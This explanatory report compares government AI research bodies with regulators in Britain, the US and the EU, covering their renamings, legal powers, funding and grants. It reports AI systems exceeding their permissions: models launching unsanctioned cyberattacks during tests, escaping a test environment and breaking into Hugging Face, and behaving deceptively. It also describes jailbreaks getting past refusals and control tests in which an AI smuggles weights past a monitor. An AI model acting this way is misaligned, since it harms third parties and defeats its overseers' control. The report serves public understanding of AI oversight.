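# Government research on frontier AI capabilities and risks, and how it differs from regulation

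## What is the science of frontier AI capabilities and risks?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems people build on them. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions, whereas a narrow one does a single job, such as playing chess. The British government adopted a similar definition in 2023, covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, *UK Department of Science, Innovation & Technology publishes papers on frontier AI* (2023). Because the definition refers to "today's" models, which models qualify changes over time. The examples in 2023 were ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, but the versions available then would not qualify now.

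Since 2023, several governments have employed scientists to study frontier AI models directly and find out what the models can do, how that could lead to harm and which protections work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself the world's largest government team of this kind in *Our Research Agenda*, its public plan from May 2025. The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory.

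### Capability, propensity, risk and safeguard

People often confuse these four ideas when they argue about AI. Suppose a model can find mistakes in a program's code that let an outsider break into a computer.

A capability is something a system can do when a competent person tries to get the best out of it. A model that can find a usable flaw in a program, given the code and decent tools, has that capability even if nobody ever asks it to look for one. How much capability testers find depends partly on how hard they try. In 2026, researchers reported on the AI Security Institute's *Blog* that the measured capability of AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps on their own) changes when testers raise the limit on computing.

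A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Of two models that can find software flaws, one might attack only if a user asked, while the other might break into a third party's software because that was a quick way to finish an ordinary job. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found something close to this in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on.) In October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during a cyber test, in an incident that involved real people and organisations. A test of capability alone would have missed the worrying part, which was that nobody had authorised the attack.

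Risk combines how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Many of the factors that determine it are outside the model.

The risk from a capability depends first on who has access to it. If only the company that wrote a program can use a model to search it for flaws, the flaws found can be repaired, and the capability makes everyone a little safer. Engineers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) did a small version of this in July 2026, when they used frontier models to look for security mistakes in the institute's research platform. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download the model and alter it, so criminals have the same capability. Open models also catch up quickly. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most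 of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On that evidence, a developer that keeps a flaw-finding model closed gives potential victims some months to prepare.

Risk also depends on how much difference the model makes to a person who means harm. A professional intruder may have been able to find the flaw without the model, while a beginner may not know what to do with it once the model has found it. The AI Security Institute therefore planned studies that compare less skilled people using AI with similar people who have only the internet. It also tries to estimate how much expertise a person needs to draw a given capability out of a model.

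The risk also depends on the state of the target. A flaw in software that updates itself overnight is of little use to an attacker by the end of the week, but the same flaw in an old hospital network could stay open for years. AISI's plan therefore includes research into which systems are most exposed and whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more. So a model that can find software flaws could lower risk, raise it slightly or raise it a great deal. Estimating the risk takes further evidence about people and computers, which is generally harder to collect than the test result.

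A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm from an AI system. The AI Security Institute distinguishes safeguards at the level of the model, the system, access and maintenance. For the flaw-finder, the developer could train the model to refuse to write attack code, screen requests with a filter, check who its customers are, and keep a team on hand to repair these protections when somebody gets past them. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the last three become largely unworkable, and users can remove the trained refusals with further training.

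Refusals also show why capability and propensity need separate tests. Training a model to refuse changes what it tends to do but usually leaves the underlying skill intact, so a developer who reports that a model refuses to attack computers has not shown that it is unable to. AISI researchers built AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, and found that leading models complied with a surprising number of malicious requests even without jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round refusals. Simple jailbreaks also worked, and the jailbroken agents kept their abilities and could carry a harmful plan through several steps.

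### What AISI studies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses what to research by asking whether a harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it notably worse, and whether a government laboratory is the right place to work on it. AISI divides its work into research on risks and research on solutions, and says it cannot publish all of it.

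The flaw-finding model falls under cyber misuse. The team working on this area starts from scenarios that could do serious damage, such as an attack on national infrastructure, and works back to the capabilities an AI would need for each. By May 2025 the team had built more than 80 automated tests. Criminal misuse covers other crime, and the institute studies it with the Home Office and the police. In one exercise, researchers compiled questions a fraudster might ask, including how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. They put the questions to a range of models and had another AI grade how helpful the answers were.

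The plan covers chemical and biological misuse under the name "dual-use science", with a note that it will give no details. The AI Security Institute has since published some of this work. Its October 2026 study of AI models that work with proteins found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is an effective safeguard, though further training may undo it. A companion study tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection.

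The autonomous systems team studies whether an AI could escape human control, either through misuse or on its own. It borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with an accident and work backward to the failures that would have to combine to cause it. Researchers then break a large capability they fear into smaller ones they can test. They wrote 50 tasks for self-replication across the internet. In one, the AI has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI noticing.

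Research on human influence and societal resilience focuses more on people than on machines. Human influence covers persuasion, deception and the one-sided emotional bonds that some users form with chatbots. AISI studies these mostly in experiments with volunteers, including a game in which a detective questions another player by chat and judges whether the answers are honest. A chatbot can play either role. Societal resilience was new in 2025. Its researchers track how businesses and individuals use AI, and look for problems that build slowly, such as overreliance or markets made unstable by many AI agents interacting. Much of the evidence comes from interviews and field observation, so this part of the programme resembles social science more than software testing.

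The science of evaluation is the study of the tests themselves. The AI Security Institute lists "immature measurement tools and protocols" and "haphazard data analysis" among the field's problems. One of its teams checks the institute's own claims. Another works on elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and extra training to bring out a model's best performance, because weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

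On the solutions side, one team attacks developers' safeguards to find the weak points. Two more deal with the possibility that the AI itself is the adversary. One works on alignment, which aims to build systems that do not try to cause harm, and the other works on control, which assumes that alignment may have failed and looks for monitoring and restrictions that would still hold. AISI held in 2025 that nobody could reliably stop a sufficiently capable system from getting round its safeguards. Its alignment team began with honesty because a deceptive system could hide its other faults. The team looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that some claim about a system must be true if its training has converged, meaning that it has settled on a stable result. But a training run might never try the behaviour that would have scored best. It would then not have converged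 in the required sense and the proof would not apply, so the team also has to find ways to show that training explored enough.

### Two kinds of public body

A research body is a public organisation that produces evidence about AI systems and gives advice based on that evidence. It has no power to penalise a company, and it can typically examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

A regulator is a public authority that applies legal rules to companies and can investigate them, give them orders or penalise them. An early British example is the factory inspectorate of 1833. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said Parliament needed the inspectorate because its existing child labour laws had achieved little with nobody to enforce them.

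AISI and CAISSI are both research bodies, and they have stayed so through several changes of name.

### Origins and renamings

The UK's AI Safety Institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October the Prime Minister announced that the taskforce would become a more permanent body, as Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The institute opened on 2 November, the second day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Countries at the summit agreed to back a shared report on the state of the science, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

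The taskforce's job narrowed when it became an institute. Besides researching safety, the taskforce had been looking for uses of AI in public services and trying to strengthen the country's AI industry. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that those functions stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and only the safety research moved to the institute. The institute was to study misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *National Institutions for AI Safety* explained that the institute would neither regulate nor make policy. The same newsletter covered the US AI Safety Institute, which the White House had just announced as part of NIST following an executive order on AI.

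On 14 February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quoted the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, as promising that its work "won't change". That was mostly true, though the government added the criminal misuse team, as Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Critics objected that the institute's scope no longer included bias, and the research plan of three months later does not cover it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses. But the research plan kept loss of control, alignment and effects on society, so the programme is much broader than "security" suggests.

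The American AI Safety Institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that left its responsibilities largely the same. Days later, on 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre stayed within NIST and went on testing models by voluntary agreement, but its emphasis changed. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and did not mention loss of control. The centre was also to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and, unusually for a measurement laboratory, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary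 regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The 2026 renaming came from a change of vocabulary across the US government. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By 12 October CAISI had become CAISSI, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order reuses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence until Congress passes another, so the new term does not mean AI that surpasses people.

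The centre's tasks, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match the 2025 list almost word for word, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory is no longer named. However, in November former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently brought the centre's staff informally under one of its own offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the centre had no permanent head.

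AISI has also changed departments. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and shared out its functions, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the Prime Minister. The government's page for the AI Security Institute now places it there, but the institute's own website still had DSIT in its footer on 30 November, when its directors posted de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The mission is the same in both places: to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In October, though, Narayan, the minister for AI, said the institute would also take a significant part in shaping technical standards.

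## What can a regulator do that a research body cannot?

When AISI finds that an unreleased model will help people do something dangerous, it tells the developer, and the developer decides what happens next. A regulator can take some of that decision away from the developer. How much depends on which legal powers the regulator holds, because legislatures grant them separately. A regulator may be able to read a company's files but not test its model, or fine the company for breaking a promise but not stop a release.

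### The powers, one at a time

The other powers mostly exist to enforce binding rules. The European Union has the most detailed set in the AI Act, a 2024 law whose duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. Developers there must follow a few state laws and general ones, such as the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Britain has only general and sectoral laws, which its government presents as a choice. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), British regulators concentrate on how people use AI in particular settings and avoid "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules".

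A regulator can compel a company to hand over information, while a research body without that power has to rely on what the company chooses to share. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply its technical documentation and other information. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that refusing is itself an offence, so the Commission can penalise a refusal without first proving that the model is dangerous. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can issue a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. If a company resists, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Britain's Information Commissioner can demand information about how a developer handles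 personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can question online services, but neither power was designed for finding out whether a model helps people make nerve agents.

The power to demand access to the model itself is rarer. A company's documents describe the tests it chose to run, and an outside tester may want to run different ones. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Office can use this power when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a serious risk at European level. British and American authorities have no comparable power over frontier models, so AISI and CAISI rely on developers agreeing to the tests.

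The Information Commissioner can also inspect offices in data protection cases. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models contain no right to search premises, so inspecting a frontier model in the EU means testing it and reading the files.

If a regulator finds something wrong, it may be able to order changes. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider meet its obligations and, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, that it reduce the risk. A provider that ignores the request can be fined. The FTC has to win a case or settle one to get an order, but the order can be drastic. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition algorithms it had built with its users' pictures. This is a precedent for making a company destroy a model, though the order came well after Everalbum had built and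 used the algorithms.

None of the three jurisdictions licenses frontier models, so a developer can release one without official permission. The EU comes closest to a veto, since the Commission can restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer has published the model's weights, however, no order will retrieve the copies. In the US, the FTC could ask a court for an injunction, but it would need grounds for believing that the company was breaking a law the FTC enforces.

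The fines that regulators can impose vary widely. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. California's limit is $1 million per violation. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can fine companies that break a specific rule or an earlier order.

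| Power over frontier AI | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set binding rules | No rules specific to frontier models; sector laws apply | States; no federal frontier statute | AI Act |
| Demand documents | Sector regulators, within their fields | FTC, for consumer protection; some state filing duties | AI Office |
| Demand access to a model | Nobody | Nobody | AI Office |
| Inspect | Information Commissioner, for personal data | FTC works through documents and testimony | AI Office can test the model, but not search offices |
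| Order changes | Sector regulators, mainly on uses | FTC or state attorneys general, usually through a case | Commission |
| Stop a release | Nobody, in advance | Nobody, without a court | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| Fine | Sector regulators, under their own laws | States; FTC for breaches of orders and specific rules | Commission, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Of these, held by the research body | AISI: none | CAISSI: none | AI Office: carries out all the Commission's powers |

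### Britain regulates uses

More British regulators oversee uses of AI than the table shows. A diagnostic tool built on a frontier model may count as a medical device, in which case it must satisfy the medicines regulator. A bank that lets a model decide who gets a loan answers to the financial regulators and, because the decision uses personal data, to the Information Commissioner.

Relying on sector regulators works reasonably well when a harm falls within one sector, but badly when a general-purpose model could help someone write malware or might break into computers while carrying out a task. No sector regulator is responsible for the model before that happens, and afterwards it is mostly a matter for the police. AISI studies these dangers, so Britain's best evidence about frontier models concerns risks that none of its regulators is responsible for preventing.

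It is unclear whether this will last. In September 2026 a House of Commons committee asked the government about its approach to regulating AI. Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 23 September that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit them to any particular one.

### The FTC's subpoenas

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Several unreleased models had recently hacked websites or behaved deceptively during testing. The FTC had opened its investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic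 and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

The FTC's request for marketing materials in an investigation of hacking follows from its legal authority. The agency has no general mandate to make AI safe, but it can act when a business treats consumers unfairly or misleads them, so what a company told its customers about safety matters as much as what its models did. This authority fits the incidents poorly. If a model under test breaks into a third party's website, the victim is the website's owner, who may never have bought anything from the developer or read its advertising.

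Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, without naming them (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that same day and warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A regulator's power to demand testimony under oath can therefore affect a company long before anyone proves a violation.

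Officials can also aim this power at a particular company. Anthropic had told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. A research body that treats a developer unfairly can embarrass it or lose its cooperation, but an unfair subpoena takes up at least months of the developer's lawyers' time.

### The states write the rules

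California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapons attack.

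SB 53 largely lets each company decide what goes in its framework, so a developer that promises little has little to comply with. But for years developers could rewrite or ignore the safety policies they published, and now the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework. The free-market American Enterprise Institute approves of this approach, and its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

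New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature had agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws now have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists a further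 penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the required disclosures.

New York goes further than California in one respect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the law creates an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules, so the office can add detail without going back to the legislature. The department normally supervises banks and insurers, but it will also oversee large AI developers whether or not they have anything to do with finance, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, with requirements on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

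Congress may override the state laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or the courts can displace a state law. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override them, but it would create a federal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December.

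### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the President and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is neither research nor regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way.

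Under the Accord, government scientists don't test anything, and officials can't penalise a company for ignoring it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the Vice President used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to the Accord's text, though, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

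The Accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after meeting the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have held a board committee meeting to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

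These deadlines are fairly undemanding. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that a company can meet the deadline for auditors by signing a contract, since nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. The standards are internal, so each company will presumably write the rules that its own auditor checks. Still, an auditor who is inside the company and reports to the board could learn things that neither CAISSI nor the FTC would know to ask about.

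The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the Accord. In October its leaders warned AI companies, as a regulator might, that they would not tolerate late incident reports, weak fixes or attempts to dodge blame. But the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers and started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

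The Accord sets no penalty for a company that fails to report an incident, but companies have other reasons to take it seriously. One of the Force's vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the FTC, which sent out its subpoenas the day before that first meeting. The FTC has also long treated broken public promises as a form of deception, most often with privacy policies. In principle it could do the same with promises about safety, although the wording "will aim to" makes such a promise hard to break.

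### The EU AI Office does both jobs

The European Commission holds the legal powers over general-purpose models and leaves its AI Office to exercise them. The Office also does some of the work of a research body. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing.

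Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has some basic duties, wherever it is based. It must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to do serious damage across the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will.

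Article 55 gives providers of these models four further obligations:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at European level;
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and the computers it runs on adequately secure.

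The article does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is too high. Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice that fills in much of the detail, or show that they comply in some other way. Research therefore matters a good deal to enforcement, because the Office cannot decide whether a company tested its model properly unless somebody knows what proper testing involves.

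The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". They can do this if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk and its provider has not been treating it that way. The alert must give the facts and the experts' reasons. The Commission does not have to act on it, but an alert is one of the grounds on which the Office can open an evaluation and demand access to the model. If the panel needs information from a company, it can ask the Commission to demand it. A warning from AISI's scientists has no such legal effect, even if they are just as well informed.

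The duties on providers applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The drawback of this delay became obvious in July 2026, when two OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Commission could not enforce any duty OpenAI had to report the incident for another few weeks.

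The Commission has since moved fairly quickly to request information from providers. On 24 August its AI Office issued the first formal requests, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He now thinks the Office expects providers to have their paperwork ready. More than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the copyright and transparency requests were aimed especially at providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. The Office also opened channels for complaints,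 for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

Asked on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised recall in public in connection with particular incidents. As far as public reports show, it had not used that power by early December, or fined any provider of a general-purpose model. It's too early to read much into this, since a company has the right to see the preliminary findings and respond before any fine. But 36 evaluators are few for a market with more than 30 providers, several of which release new models every few months.

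### Elsewhere

Most other countries with a research body have kept it apart from enforcement. Japan's AI Safety Institute produces guidance and evaluation methods, and the country's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and advise companies but sets no fines. South Korea has an institute and a separate law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law lets the science ministry order corrections and impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), although the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year. Singapore's institute is based at a university, and the government relies mainly on voluntary frameworks and testing tools. Canada opened its institute in November 2024, two months before its proposed AI law died when Parliament was suspended. China has the strongest control over launches of any of these countries. Its AI safety association is a loose network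 of research organisations, but the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, requires security assessments and registration for public chatbots that could influence opinion, which in practice works as approval before launch. Much of this review concerns political content, so its main purpose is not to stop dangerous capabilities.

### One test result in three cities

Suppose that on Monday, government testers find that a new American model will carry out a complete cyberattack on a realistic copy of a water company's network. The model is supposed to refuse, but a tester found a jailbreak in an afternoon. The developer plans to release the model worldwide on Thursday.

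In London, the testers work for AISI and have the model because the developer lent it to them. On Tuesday they can show the developer the jailbreak, recommend a fix and advise it to wait. They can also brief ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. How much they can publish depends on what they agreed with the developer. If the developer goes ahead on Thursday anyway, no British authority has a power designed to stop it. Under Britain's security rules for essential services, officials could press the water companies, the likely victims of the attack, to repair their networks, and might end up giving them orders while only advising the developer.

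In Washington, CAISSI can give the developer the same advice and tell the White House, which can call the chief executive. Under the Accord, the developer's own safety team, if it has one yet, should already be dealing with the problem. The FTC could send a subpoena on Tuesday, but it would need a court order to stop Thursday's release, and it would struggle to show that the company had misled or injured consumers with a product they could not yet buy. California might have a better case. If the developer's published framework promises not to release a model like this without stronger safeguards, releasing it would break state law, and the attorney general could sue on Friday for up to $1 million per violation.

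In Brussels, the testers work for the AI Office and have the model because they demanded it under Article 92 of the AI Act. Their legal position is stronger if some version of the model is already on the European market, because the Act's duties attach to models that companies place there. On Tuesday the Commission can demand the developer's own test records by a set deadline. Because the worrying result came from a formal evaluation, it can also ask the developer to fix the jailbreak, or to keep the model off the European market until it does. It could not fine the developer that day, but it could do so later if the developer refused. The Commission would probably start by talking to the developer, and might accept a promise to delay the release, which it can make legally binding.

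Even a successful order from Brussels would cover only the European market. The developer could still release the model everywhere else on Thursday, and someone outside the EU could use it to attack a European water company.

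## Who pays for the research, and how much?

Taxpayers fund most of what AISI and CAISI do, and the sums are small by the standards of the AI industry. AISI, probably the best-funded body of its kind, has about £66 million a year. Developers already test their own models, so it isn't obvious that the public should pay for any of this work.

### The case for public money

The usual economic argument is that knowledge about danger is a public good. If a researcher discovers that a common type of safeguard fails, every developer can fix it and every government can plan for it, including those that paid nothing. A company that funds the research pays the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so companies will tend to fund too little. Countries have the same incentive. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other governments (Prime Minister's Office,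 *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A government that expects such offers has less reason to build its own institute.

Companies also have weak reasons to publish what they find. Publishing a bad result about its own model can lose a developer customers and be used against it in court, while publishing a good new test may help a competitor. Developers still publish a fair amount, partly to build a reputation for care and partly because California now requires some of it, but they choose what to release beyond what is legally required.

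Some tests require knowledge that companies are not allowed to have. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details matter, and many of those are secret. Anthropic therefore built its 2025 filter for nuclear conversations with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile.

Ministers also need advice from people with no commercial interest in AI. In late November 2026 Burnham asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind how concerned they were about the pace of progress. Each knows more than any official about his company's unreleased models, but also stands to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what governments do next. Burnham could compare their answers with a briefing from AISI, and he then asked AISI to publish that briefing.

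The first two arguments justify public money but not necessarily a government laboratory, since a university or charity could do the same work, and some charities already pay for it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The best reasons for having an institute within government are secret knowledge and advice to ministers, which are harder to buy from outside.

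### How the money reaches researchers

An in-house institute suits work that needs secrecy, quick answers or a close relationship with developers. The UK's in-house institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI), received £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets for several years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money came from a £2 billion AI plan that runs for four financial years from April 2026, according to Highways Magazine. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million that AISI gives as its annual funding. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the extra money, but if AISI spends it over the three years to March 2030, it will have about £100 million a year.

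CAISI gets roughly a ninth of the annual funding of the UK's AISI, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States. In the 2024 budget, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on what was then the US AI Safety Institute, and the 2026 budget kept the centre at about that level.

Open grant calls are useful when funders don't yet know who will have a good idea. AISI's largest open call is the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That averages about £450,000 per project. One recipient, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists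 led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how people could use incentives and information to steer AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the outcome of a training run easier to predict.

None of these recipients is British, which is easy to defend if the findings are a public good. Some of the money also comes from abroad, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several charities and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes.

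The institute matches each shortlisted team with a research sponsor, who works with them on the full application for four weeks. It pays successful teams monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones, although it will consider a single advance payment in exceptional cases (AI Security Institute guidance for applicants). A nonprofit with three employees may find it harder to wait for the money than a university would, even though the call was open to start-ups and independent teams anywhere in the world.

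Grant programmes are also easy to stop. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that in February the institute planned to open a second round that summer, but by August it thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026. It still expected to run other academic grants. The institute's *Grants* describes its two smaller schemes. The Challenge Fund supports research on safeguards and misuse, and the Systemic Safety Grants fund research on what happens when hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on AI.

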